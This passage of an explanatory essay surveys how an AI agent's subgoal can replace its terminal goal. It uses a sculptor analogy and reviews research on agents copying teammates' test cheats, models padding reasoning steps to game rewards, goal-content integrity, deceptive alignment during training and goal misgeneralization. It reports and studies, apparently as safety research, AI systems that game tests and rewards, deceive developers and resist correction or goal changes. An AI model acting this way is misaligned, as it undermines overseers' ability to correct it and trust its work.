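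The effect depended heavily on the agent's context. Agents that saw an accepted cheat and then got a new problem in the same conversation cheated on it 70% of the time, even though the record for that problem was empty. Agents that had seen no cheat did so 32% of the time. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared (39% against 32%). The weights were the same throughout, so most of the carry-over must have come from the part of the conversation that the notes left out.

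Claude Opus 5.5 behaved differently from all the OpenAI models in the study. It never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. But this can't be a general difference between the two companies' models. Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues, also from 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

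## Whether a capable agent would notice and correct the replacement

Stronger models generally did better in the experiments on language-model agents, so replacement may be a weakness that disappears as agents become more capable. The optimistic argument for this goes as follows:

1. An agent judges its subgoals by its terminal goal.
2. A capable agent can tell when a subgoal has stopped serving that goal.
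3. So a capable agent drops the subgoal.

The argument works for Yudkowsky's decision system, which calculates each action's value from its terminal goal. But he worries in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* that the human brain doesn't keep terminal and instrumental values apart. Someone who wants to ban guns to reduce crime may need a moment to realize that reducing crime is also only a means of protecting people's lives and happiness.

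### Goals mixed with habits

The first premise assumes that an agent stores its terminal goal separately from its habits and skills. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behavior in training to gain power later, calls this "clean" goal-directedness. A clean agent has a "goal slot" and an engine that uses the agent's knowledge, reasoning and skills to pursue whatever is in the slot. In a "messy" agent, goal-directed behavior comes from a mix of heuristics, impulses and desires that particular situations trigger, so it is hard to say which parts are terminal goals, subgoals, skills or beliefs. Carlsmith doesn't find the distinction fully clear, and thinks people fall between the two extremes.

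A clean sculptor has "Alice is happy" as the goal and works out everything else from it. A messy sculptor picks up the chisel every morning out of habit, enjoys finishing a piece, and likes to see Alice smile. This sculptor may notice Alice yawning and feel bad about it, but the yawn may not affect the habit of starting another sculpture.

Greater capability might make an agent cleaner, in that it would rely less on habits and more on reasoning about its goal. People can reason their way through unfamiliar tasks, and developers want AI systems that can do the same. But Carlsmith points out that habits are often faster and better in familiar conditions. A bond trader with good rules of thumb will often outperform one who reasons about every trade, even though the same rules would fail in another market. Any agent with limited resources and experience therefore has some reason to stay messy.

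Even a perfectly rational agent wouldn't check its subgoals all the time. Suppose a sculpture takes 20 hours, asking Alice whether she still enjoys them takes 1 hour, and the chance that she loses interest just before any given piece is 1%. A sculptor who asks before every nth piece will make (n − 1)/2 unwanted sculptures, on average, before finding out. The time lost per piece, in hours, is

1/n + 0.01 × 20 × (n − 1)/2

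This is 1 hour if the sculptor asks before every piece and falls to its minimum, about 0.53 hours, if they ask before every third piece. If the chance of boredom is only 1 in 10,000, asking before every 32nd piece is best. An efficient sculptor will therefore sometimes keep carving after Alice has become bored, but only until the next check.

Carlsmith also doubts that an agent's motive can always be changed without changing how well the agent performs. He imagines two equally capable applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob cares about animals and wants to donate his wages to animal charities. Fred doesn't care about animals or money but loves the work. Fred will probably do the job better, because compassion will distract Bob. Similarly, a sculptor who loves carving may make better sculptures than one who carves only for Alice. If so, training that selects for good sculptures could favor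 an agent that wants them for their own sake.

### Would a capable agent settle on a fixed goal?

AI researchers also disagree about whether a capable agent would have a fixed terminal goal. People achieve far more than other apes, yet their goals change over a lifetime, often with their approval. They seem to apply general abilities to one goal after another, without a permanent goal that the others serve. An AI system built this way might be uncertain about its values and open to persuasion.

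One counterargument is that an agent whose goals keep changing wastes effort. Suppose that on weekdays the sculptor wants Alice to be happy, but on weekends the sculptor wants only sculptures. On Friday the sculptor has a reason to lock the marble away, and on Saturday a reason to break the lock. The weekday and weekend sculptors could both do better by agreeing on a compromise and keeping to it, so a capable agent might make its goals stable even if they didn't start out that way. However, the compromise could give Alice's happiness very little weight.

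Another argument is that a sophisticated agent must act as if it maximizes expected utility, because otherwise someone could offer it a series of trades that guarantees a loss. Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* concludes that this argument fails. The post *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* suggests that imperfectly rational agents will sometimes try to become more rational, but may be unable to improve themselves past certain limits. Even an agent that maximizes expected utility perfectly might assign that utility to sculptures.

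In a post on instrumental and terminal goals, Richard Ngo doubts that terminal goals are a separate kind of thing and compares goals to genes. The genes for chlorophyll in plants rarely change because so many other genes depend on them. The chlorophyll genes might look like evolution's terminal goal, since other genes evolve in ways that help to pass them on. Ngo thinks that people's strategies "crystallize" in a similar way, as later strategies come to depend on them. The sculptor may keep carving because their income, friends and daily routine now depend on it, without ever having decided that sculptures are good in themselves.

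A reply to Ngo's analogy compares subgoals to employees. A company usually fires people who stop being useful, but some are hard to fire, and a large staff can pressure the leaders. If the founders had a button that would keep the company to its original purpose with no drawbacks, they would presumably press it. The reply suggests that more rational agents will come closer to having such a button. This is a good reason to expect capable agents to keep their subgoals under control, provided the original goal still determines how they use the button. If making sculptures has already replaced that goal, a more capable agent will use the button to keep making sculptures.

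### When sculptures have become the terminal goal

The second premise may be true and still not help Alice, because a robot that wants sculptures for their own sake can know that she is bored and still want them. Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) concludes from this that a highly intelligent system would use its intelligence to achieve its goal rather than decide that the goal is pointless.

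Such a robot may also have a reason to resist correction. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its present final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them in the future. He calls this *goal-content integrity*. It applies only to final goals, because an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns. The robot therefore has a reason to keep Alice's happiness as its final goal, but once sculptures have replaced her happiness, it has the same reason to keep sculptures as its final goal.

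In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues worked out when this reasoning holds. They conclude that an agent's ability to change itself is harmless if and only if the agent foresees how a change would affect its later behavior and judges that future by its current goal.

For example, suppose a robot wants Alice to be happy, and pressing a button would make it want sculptures instead. Over the next ten days, it expects to make her happy on nine days if it keeps its goal. If it presses the button, it will make ten sculptures and she will be happy on only three days. Its choice depends on how it scores those ten days:

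| How the robot scores the future | Score if it keeps its goal | Score if it presses the button | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| By its present goal, foreseeing the change in its behavior | 9 | 3 | Keeps its goal |
| By whatever goal it will have then | 9 | 10 | Presses the button |
| By its present goal, without foreseeing the change in its behavior | 9 | 9 | Either |

The second robot resembles a chess-playing agent that Everitt and colleagues describe. The designer wants the agent to find good moves, but it discovers a bug that lets it rewrite its utility function to give the highest score whatever happens.

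Only the first robot reliably keeps trying to make Alice happy. But a robot that already wants sculptures could score the future in the same way. If Alice's brother offers it a button that would make it care about her again, and it expects to make ten sculptures with its present goal but only two after pressing the button, it will refuse. Everitt and colleagues' result is about agents keeping the goals they have, whether or not anyone wanted them to have those goals.

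An agent might also protect its goal during training. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a system that plans far ahead. It behaves as its developers want throughout training so that they don't modify it, then pursues its own goal. The robot might cook dinner for everyone who dislikes sculptures until the brother stops training it. This strategy makes sense only if the robot cares about the distant future. The paper notes that a robot that only wants to fetch a coffee has no use for survival once it has fetched it. A robot that wants to finish one particular sculpture likewise has no reason to protect that goal once the sculpture is finished.

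Bostrom also lists situations in which an agent might change its own final goals. It might do so because it wants other people to trust it, because others have preferences about its goals, or because it wants to be an agent with certain values, such as compassion. A robot that wants sculptures but also wants to be compassionate might let Alice's brother correct it.

Another of Bostrom's exceptions could make replacement more likely. An agent has a reason to delete part of its utility function if storing and processing that part takes a lot of resources compared with the chance that it will ever matter. Suppose the robot's concern for people who dislike sculptures would gain it 5 units of utility whenever it met such a person. If it thinks the probability of this is 1 in 10,000, the concern is worth 0.0005 units. If keeping the concern uses resources worth 0.001 units, the robot should delete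 it. If the robot then meets Alice, it will have no reason to stop carving, even though it made no mistake when it simplified its goal.

Goal-content integrity is also more complicated when an agent has several goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that something useful for one goal may not be useful for an agent's goals as a whole. The paper makes this point about self-preservation, but it also applies to protecting a goal. A robot that wants sculptures and wants to obey Alice's brother may let him change it, depending on how much weight it gives each goal.

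### The timing objection

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish *means-rationality*, taking suitable means to one's ends, from *ends-rationality*, choosing one's ends for good reasons. The usual case for goal preservation relies only on means-rationality. They argue that an agent doesn't violate means-rationality by abandoning a goal, because it no longer has the goal that it would be failing to pursue.

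In a simplified version of an example from Southan and colleagues, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. This will take her two days, but she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. She paints on the first day, doesn't press the button, and leaves the wall unfinished on the second day because she no longer cares. In their view, she was never irrational, because she worked toward her goal on the first day and didn't have it on the second.

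A critic in an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* replies that Marian was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall and knew she wouldn't get one without it. Southan and colleagues anticipated this objection. They answer that means-rationality doesn't forbid setting oneself up to fail at a goal one will no longer have when the failure occurs.

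The critic seems right if Marian's goal is about the wall. She wanted the wall to be blue even if she later stopped caring about it. Similarly, a sculptor who wants Alice to be happy next year has a reason today not to become someone who ignores her.

The disagreement is also narrower than it looks. In the discussion, Southan accepts that preserving a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. He claims only that abandoning the goal isn't irrational, and he doesn't predict what AI systems will do. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that instrumental rationality biases an agent toward preserving its desires, even when those desires are selected at random.

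If Southan and colleagues are right, their argument gives little support to the hope that a capable agent would correct the replacement. A robot that could rationally stop wanting sculptures would have no particular reason to start caring about Alice again, and one that still cared about her could just as rationally stop.

### An agent that questions its top goal

The optimistic argument also assumes that an agent that asks what its subgoals are for will find a definite goal at the top, but language models may not have one. Seth Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, imagines SuperClaude, an agent trained to be helpful, harmless and honest. While evaluating a product, it sorts the reviews into real and fake ones, then asks itself why it did this. It answers that it wanted to judge the product, and that it wanted to do that because the user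 told it to. It might stop there, or it might ask why it does what users tell it to.

A sculptor needs this habit of asking what each step is for in order to notice that carving no longer serves Alice. But SuperClaude has no written top-level goal, so it has to interpret the tendencies that training left in its weights. In Herd's examples, it might decide that its goal is to follow instructions, or to be helpful, harmless and honest in the way its creators intended. But it might also decide that being helpful means following any suggestion in its context, even if no human is involved, or that being harmless means forcing people to be safe. The sculptor's robot might similarly decide that Alice's happiness means never letting her be upset.

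The agent might then make its conclusion permanent. Once it realizes that its goals compete for resources and that a less important one could take over later, it has a reason to rank them and protect the ones at the top. Herd had hoped this would preserve the goals that developers gave an agent. He now thinks the agent is more likely to first reconsider which of its goals really matter.

Herd is unsure how likely any of this is. An agent trained to be nice may settle on nice goals, or it may see no reason to question them. As of September 2025, he had found no direct experiments on what happens when models reason about their top goals. The closest was a 2024 study by Lucassen and colleagues, which essentially tested whether GPT-4-era models would move sensibly from a subgoal back up to its parent goal. An agent could be very good at this and still misinterpret its top goal.

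### Cocoa powder for a cake

Some researchers see an advantage in subordinate goals. In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals*, John Wentworth and David Lorell (2025) imagine someone whose only goal is to bake a chocolate cake. While getting the cocoa powder they need, this person cares very much about keeping the oven and eggs intact, because they can't bake the cake without them. Once the cake is done, they don't care if the oven melts or the leftover eggs break.

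On this view, subgoals are friendlier than terminal goals because an agent pursuing a subgoal has reason not to wreck its other subgoals. Suppose a robot needs marble to make Alice a sculpture. If it wants the marble only for her sake, it won't drag the block across her piano or spend her dinner money on it, whereas a robot that wants marble as an end in itself has no reason to care about her piano or her dinner. The robot that wants marble only as a subgoal should also be easier to stop, because it loses interest in marble once it learns that Alice doesn't want the sculpture.

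These advantages last only while the subgoal remains subordinate. If the baker starts to want cocoa powder for its own sake, they no longer have a reason to protect the eggs, the oven or even the cake. Wentworth and Lorell's argument therefore gives a good reason to keep subgoals subordinate, but it doesn't show that they will stay that way.

Even when a goal is subordinate, an agent pursuing it protects only what the terminal goal requires. The baker is careful with the eggs because the cake needs them, not because someone else might want them for breakfast. If a robot's terminal goal is to control Alice's house, then in pursuing its subgoals it will protect whatever helps it do that, and it will be careful with Alice only as long as she is useful.

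### Narrowing that removes a hidden goal

Value concretization might also do some good. In *deceptive alignment*, an AI system behaves as its developers want only so that it can pursue a different goal later. Suppose a robot secretly wants to control Alice's brother's savings, and makes Alice happy so that her brother will trust it. In *Value systematization*, Ngo suggests that if the hidden goal rarely affects the robot's actions directly, it might be simpler for the robot to care about Alice's happiness for its own sake. Further training might then replace the hidden goal with what had been a means to it, which would be better for Alice and her brother.

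Carlsmith gives another reason deception may be hard to sustain. A deceptive system behaves well because it has calculated that this will bring it power, and it has to be ready to stop, so its good habits can't be completely automatic. He thinks there is a case that this requires cleaner goals than ordinary helpfulness does. A messy robot that has practiced being kind to Alice for years might stay kind even when it gets the chance to take the money.

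However, the hidden goal may still affect the robot's behavior. If the robot decides to be kind each time by reasoning that kindness will get it the money, removing that goal would also remove its reason to be kind, and its reward would fall. Concretization could begin only once the robot's kindness no longer depended on this reasoning. A robot that foresaw this might deliberately keep thinking about the money, since goal-content integrity gives it a reason to preserve its hidden goal.

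Ngo doesn't expect concretization to settle the matter. He thinks an AI system might combine its values into a broader and more dangerous one only after it encounters new situations. He compares this to a politician who promises to govern well but thinks seriously about how to use power only after winning office. Such a system might have had no hidden goal for training to remove.

A pressure toward simplicity also removes unused goals whether they are good or bad. In the 1,000 homes where everyone loved sculptures, the unused goal was people's happiness. If Alice's brother rewards the robot for her smiles, concretization might remove its secret interest in his money but leave making her smile as its only goal.

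## Ways to keep a subgoal tied to its goal

A capable agent won't necessarily notice and correct it on its own when a subgoal replaces its goal, so designers have looked for ways to keep the two tied together. The right method depends on what went wrong. A reminder about Alice may be enough for a sculptor who has forgotten her, but it won't help a robot that wants sculptures for their own sake.

### Working out the subgoal's worth from the goal

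One remedy is never to store a subgoal's desirability separately from the goal. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky calls this a *cleanly causal goal system*, which contains only supergoals, beliefs and decisions. A subgoal is a belief that one event leads to another, and an event is desirable only to the extent that the system expects it to lead to a supergoal. If the sculptor worked this way, the subgoal of making sculptures would be the belief that sculptures make Alice happy, and it would disappear if the sculptor stopped believing that.

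Yudkowsky contrasts this with a system in which desirability spreads between things that merely occur together. If such a system assigned desirability to loud noises and detected lightning along with thunder, it would assign desirability to flashes too. It might then flash its monitor on and off, and continue even though no noise followed. A causal system could also start flashing its monitor if it wrongly inferred that flashes cause noise, but it would stop once it corrected the error.

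A subgoal can also lead to something desirable without being desirable itself. Suppose cheap marble leads to a sculpture 90% of the time, and sculptures please Alice 90% of the time. Multiplying the two gives cheap marble a value of 0.81. But if sculptures made from cheap marble always crumble and never please her, the marble's true value is 0. A cleanly causal system would give the marble no desirability, provided it had information about the crumbling.

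Yudkowsky proposes telling such a system in advance how rarely a subgoal such as curiosity pays off, so that it doesn't give up too soon. If the system is 98% confident that curiosity pays off once in a thousand tries, it will still be 90% confident after 1,694 failures in a row, and its confidence will fall to 1% only after 8,483. But this also means that a clean structure doesn't guarantee quick correction. A sculptor who firmly believes that one sculpture in a thousand will transform Alice's life could keep carving for a whole career without making any error of reasoning.

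Checking a subgoal against its parent goals takes computation, but Yudkowsky thinks that a machine with fast hardware could recheck all the parent goals before every major action in a trivial amount of time. He claims that a well-designed system that does this would never be more than 1% slower than an associative one, though he offers this as a challenge to other designers rather than a measurement. If checking turns out to be slow, the system can draft a plan using quick rules of thumb and then check the whole path to the supergoal once before acting. For example, if a robot considers 50 designs for a sculpture and needs 10 minutes to work out how Alice would react to each, checking only the final choice takes 10 minutes instead of 500.

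Yudkowsky admits this shortcut isn't foolproof. The final check may show that Alice won't like the chosen design, but it won't make up for never having thought about her during planning. The system also has to recognize which actions deserve a check. Dropping a refrigerator from a third-story window does and opening a bottle of Coke doesn't, but the system could miss a large action carried out as a million tiny ones. For habits, Yudkowsky suggests recording which subgoal each one came from, so that the habit ends when the subgoal does.

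This remedy addresses outdated values, habits and intrinsification, but it is a 2001 design for a system that nobody has built. Modern AI systems learn from examples and feedback, and their designers can't simply write in goals and beliefs separately. A system built to this design would also pursue a bad supergoal. Yudkowsky therefore tells programmers never to turn one of their own subgoals into the AI's supergoal. If they want it to spend its time improving itself, they should give it their reason, which is that a better AI could help people more. Likewise, Alice's brother should tell the robot why he wants sculptures.

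### Rewarding progress only once

A robot that earns a reward only when Alice smiles may take a long time to learn anything, so her brother might want to reward the steps that lead there. Earlier examples showed how this can go wrong, with agents that circled a goal or stayed on a ladder. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that *potential-based shaping* avoids the problem. The designer gives each state a potential, Φ, which is a rough measure of how promising it is. Each time the agent moves, it receives this in addition to its usual reward:

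γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

If γ is 1, the agent gains whatever it adds to the potential and pays it back when the potential falls. Around a loop from A to B to C and back to A, the additions are

[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0

Staying in the same place also earns Φ(A) − Φ(A) = 0, so an agent gains nothing by waiting at an intermediate step.

In the three-state example with the 100-day wait, the robot got stuck because a carving day had a reward that reflected its value. Suppose the brother keeps the true rewards and uses those same values as potentials:

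| Move | Addition to the reward |
|---|---|
| Ordinary day to carving day | 18.6 − 0 = 18.6 |
| Carving day to another carving day | 18.6 − 18.6 = 0 |
| Carving day to unveiling | 19.8 − 18.6 = 1.2 |
| Unveiling to ordinary day | 0 − 19.8 = −19.8 |

The added rewards strongly encourage the robot to start carving, but they sum to zero over a full cycle. Finishing every piece still averages 0.19 a day and carving forever still averages −1, so the best policy doesn't change. Poorly chosen potentials could slow learning, but they wouldn't change which policy is best either.

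When γ is below 1, the additions around a loop don't fully cancel, but over an endless run their discounted sum is −Φ(first state) whatever the agent does, so every policy loses the same amount. If the task ends and γ is 1, the additions come to Φ(last state) − Φ(first state), and a robot that is carving when the task ends would keep its 18.6. The designer can prevent this by setting the potential to 0 wherever the task can end.

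Language models can also exploit rewards for progress. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a small model trained on math problems. It earned a reward for a correct answer and another for each step that a learned grader approved of. The model learned to write many short, pointless steps, some just a word or an emoji. Its accuracy fell from 24.9% to 11.2%, whereas rewarding only correct answers raised it to 30.6%.

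Gao and colleagues then changed each step's reward to its score minus the next step's score. Most of the scores cancel when the rewards are added up, much as in potential-based shaping, so the total depends only on the first step's score, however many steps follow. Accuracy rose to 30.7%, and to 31.4% when they also capped each step's score. The change removed the harm, but for this model, rewarding steps improved accuracy little beyond what rewarding correct answers already achieved.

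Another approach is to penalize repetition. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes models that "farm" partial credit by repeating early steps, and subtracts 0.3 from the reward when a grader detects a loop. Unlike shaping, the penalty works only for loops the grader detects. *SHAPE* (2026) instead builds on potential-based shaping to reward steps in a language model's reasoning.

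Many rewards for progress still don't have the safe form. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write bonuses for agents in small grid worlds. In one task, the agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. It succeeded 2.3% of the time without bonuses and 97.6% after the language model revised its bonuses in response to trial runs. But in a task where the agent had to get past lava, bonuses written in a single attempt lowered the success rate from 64% to 38%, although results varied widely between runs.

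Wang and colleagues point out that even a one-time bonus can change which path an agent prefers. Suppose dinner would give Alice 3 units of happiness and a sculpture would give her 2, but the robot gets a one-time bonus of 4 for buying marble. Carving the sculpture now earns the robot 6, so it doesn't cook. With potential-based shaping and the discount factor γ set to 1, two plans that start and end in the same states receive the same total bonus, so dinner remains the better choice.

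Shaping can prevent only the errors that the extra rewards would otherwise introduce. If the brother's basic reward is for sculptures rather than Alice's happiness, shaping will leave that mistake unchanged.

### Learning what people want apart from what they expect

A robot that learns from the brother's choices has a harder problem, because nobody has told it which rewards are basic. Marklund and Van Roy have it learn a reward function r and a value function V together. They keep the standard formula for choices but score each clip by its bootstrapped return, which is the sum of the rewards in the clip plus the value V of its final state.

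The machine fits both functions to the person's choices and then pursues only r. V represents what the person expects to happen later, so the reward no longer has to include those expectations.

The machine can tell the two apart if the brother compares suitable clips. In an earlier example, he picked the clip that ended with the robot carving 88% of the time, because he expected a sculpture. Now suppose he compares a clip in which the robot spends a day carving a block that then cracks with one in which it does nothing all day. Both clips end in the same state, an ordinary day, so V cancels out. If a day of carving has a reward 1 lower than an idle day, he picks the idle clip 73% of the time. From the two comparisons, the machine can learn that he dislikes carving but values what it leads to.

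Some comparisons can't provide this information. If two clips last a single step and start in the same state, their rewards cancel and only the values of their final states remain. This was the situation in the earlier theorem in which the machine learned value in place of reward. The new method could not learn r from such comparisons alone.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that if r and V fit all of a person's preferences between clips, then r ranks entire futures as the person does. They assume that a reward function can represent the person's preferences about entire futures. They also assume that the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine after it, and that the clip's influence on this imagined future eventually fades. The imagined futures don't have to be realistic.

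Marklund and Van Roy tested this on their two simulated people with different beliefs about the walls of a grid. The method recovered the same reward function from both. It needed roughly 15,000 choices to reduce the typical error to 0.1, on a scale where rewards ran from 0 to 1. That is a lot for a grid with 25 squares, though a system that generalized between similar states might need fewer. Learning was slower when the values were larger, because expectations then had more influence on the choices. Comparing clips with the same final state solved this problem.

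The simulated people chose by exactly the rule the machine assumed, and real people may not. The method also works if people consider only what happens inside a clip, because V can then be 0 everywhere. But if they judge how good each decision is, as Knox and colleagues propose, the method is reliable only when their beliefs about the environment are correct. The robot also has to be able to observe what people care about. If the clips show sculptures but never Alice, r can't depend on her happiness, and a reward for sculptures may be the best remaining explanation of her brother's choices.

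### Training where the subgoal fails

Goal misgeneralization needs a different remedy, because even a correct reward can fail to distinguish between two goals. Designers can add situations in which an agent can achieve the subgoal without achieving the goal, as in the CoinRun levels with the coin in random places.

Language models seem to need such situations too. *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) gave models examples of a user's preferences in which a deep value always occurred together with a shallow feature. For example, the user might consistently choose a formal answer that reflected universalism over an informal one that reflected justice. The test then separated the value from the style, so a model had to follow one or the other. The nine models followed the value less often than chance. Telling them to follow it helped somewhat, but they remained below chance, and larger models weren't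 reliably better. The result shows that models can't be relied on to pick the deeper explanation when both fit. It doesn't show how more varied training would affect them, because the examples were in the prompt.

Variety also helps only if the reward is accurate in the new situations. If people in 20 of 1,000 homes don't care for sculptures, a robot that always carves should earn 980. But if 15 of those 20 people smile politely at their sculpture, and the brother counts this as happiness, the robot earns 995. Its disadvantage shrinks from 20 to 5, so the training signal to correct it is much weaker.

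### How long to keep correcting the agent

If a robot still has the wrong desires after training, its designers could let it keep learning from reward. Steven Byrnes, in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, sees dangers both in continuing this learning and in stopping it. He considers a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad, humanlike abilities, that works somewhat like a brain. One part learns how the world works, and another adjusts the system's desires to fit a reward function. Byrnes calls this adjustment "sculpting".

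Suppose the robot's reward comes from a camera that counts Alice's smiles. If the reward stops changing the robot's desires while she still loves sculptures, it will keep wanting to carve after she gets bored, which is goal misgeneralization. If the reward keeps changing them, the robot will learn to cook dinner instead, which is what her brother wanted. But it may then learn to exploit an error in the reward, because threatening Alice produces more smiles than dinner does.

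There may be no right moment to stop an AI's learning, because Byrnes doubts that it will learn the intended desire before the harmful one. People get annoyed when they catch someone misleading them, so an AI may learn "don't get caught being misleading" before it learns "don't be misleading". The robot could likewise want smiles on camera from the start and never care about Alice.

Byrnes is more interested in stopping some changes while allowing others, and he suggests that human compassion works this way. In his account, the brain learns to recognize other people's feelings when those people are physically present but doesn't revise what it has learned when they are absent. As a result, most people don't gradually learn to cheat friends who aren't in the room. This is a hypothesis about the brain, and nobody has shown that the same arrangement would work in an AI.

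Designers might instead find the AI's concept of human flourishing, give the AI a very strong desire for it and keep that desire from fading. Byrnes was once more optimistic about this plan, but now worries about how the concept will change as the AI learns. When people wonder whether some strange new technology would help humanity flourish, they can consult their own feelings. An AI without those feelings might extend the concept in ways that people would find appalling.

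One commenter replied that models such as Claude can already reason in detail about fairly unusual moral cases, using intuitions from their training. Byrnes had anticipated this objection, and he thinks such cases aren't really new to the models because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. He offers no solution and describes the choice between too much and too little sculpting as "pick your poison".

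### Testing the link

Designers who can't be sure that training gave an agent the right goal can at least test the agent. Besides the devaluation test, they can use a *contingency test*, which leaves the outcome desirable but breaks its connection to the agent's action. Suppose Alice still loves sculptures, but a gallery promises to deliver one to her every day whether or not the sculptor works. A sculptor who carves only to please her should then stop.

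Researchers have run tests much like these on AI systems:

| What changed | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| The game had more keys than chests | Collected all the keys |
| The agent had destroyed all the monsters | Kept collecting shields |
| There was no door for the key to open | The key still influenced its behavior |
| A programming test expected the wrong answer | Cheated to pass it in 7% of cases when working alone |

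Langosco and colleagues ran the first of these experiments, and Shah and colleagues ran the second. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports the third, and Vaid ran the fourth. The four experiments show that some AI agents keep pursuing a means after it stops serving its purpose. But they leave out an important part of the animal procedure, in which the outcome loses its value in a separate phase and the agent then has to choose without new feedback about its action.

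*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026), a paper on using AI to study mental disorders, describes a closer equivalent. An agent first learns an action from its consequences. In a separate phase, the experimenter then either sets the outcome's reward to zero without announcing it or tells the agent that the outcome is now worthless. The two versions probably test different things, since a language model might change its behavior when told that Alice is bored but not when it has to learn this from experience.

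AI systems have one advantage over rats in such a test, because the experimenter can make identical copies of them. One copy could learn that Alice is tired of sculptures and another that she is tired of dinners. If only the first carves less, the change is specific to sculptures, but if both do, they may just be reacting to bad news.

A failed test still has several possible explanations. The paper on psychopathology notes that an agent can solve a simple task in many ways, so its behavior alone reveals little. A robot that keeps carving might want sculptures for their own sake, have only a weak record of which action produces which outcome, or not know how to do anything else. To address the last possibility, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* starts with ordinary tests of ability, then changes the layout of a grid while keeping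 the task equally difficult and checks whether the agent behaves consistently. It also looks for information about the goal in the model's internal activity, before and after the model reasons.

Passing the test is also inconclusive. A robot that stops carving when Alice gets bored may be working for her happiness, her smiles or her brother's approval, and telling these apart requires more tests. A robot that recognizes the test may also stop carving only until the test is over.

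### Reminding an agent of its goal

Language-model agents can drift from a goal during a long task even when their training gave them no desire for the subgoal. An easy remedy is to state the goal more forcefully or repeat it. Arike and colleagues measured the effect of a more forceful statement in their simulated hedge fund. When the prompt simply gave the agents the goal of maximizing profits and they were pressured to cut emissions, their scores for drift through action ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. When the goal was to cut emissions and the pressure was to maximize profits, the scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37.

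The firmer prompt added that the agent's assigned goal, either profit or low emissions, was its "one and only goal", and told it to spend its entire budget on that goal and ignore the other. Drift fell significantly for every model and both goals, with larger relative improvements for the more capable models. But the addition did more than remind the agents of their goal, so the experiment doesn't show how much the reminder alone helped.

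Even with the firmer prompt, most of the models drifted after a long time on a temporary subgoal. That prompt stated the goal only once, at the beginning. The simulation kept reminding the agents to invest most of their budget, but the reminders didn't explain what the investing was for. The results therefore don't show whether repeating the goal would have helped.

Arike and colleagues also considered whether stronger models keep to their goal by reminding themselves of it. This might explain why GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's record, but the researchers consider the evidence limited.

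The wording of a reminder probably matters too. "Make Alice happy" would help an agent whose notes no longer mention her, but not one that still believes sculptures make her happy. The second agent needs a reminder to ask Alice whether she wants another sculpture before it orders more marble, because her answer could change its mind.

### When the goal itself is hard to observe

Nearly all these remedies require some access to the original goal. A cleanly causal system has to contain it, potential-based shaping has to start from a reward that represents it, and a reminder has to state it. Yet people often use a subgoal because the goal is hard to define or observe. If Alice's brother could describe her happiness exactly and measure it every day, he could reward the robot for her happiness and would not need to mention sculptures.

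Some remedies require measuring the goal much less often than others. Training the robot on Alice's happiness requires measuring it every time the robot acts, but testing whether the robot carves for her sake requires only a few occasions when her brother knows she doesn't want a sculpture. Suppose he can find out how she really feels by talking to her for an hour. He can't do this every day, but he could do it 20 times a year and see whether the robot changes its plans when she is bored. The test still depends on Alice being honest with him. If she praises every sculpture to spare his feelings, he will conclude that the robot should keep carving.
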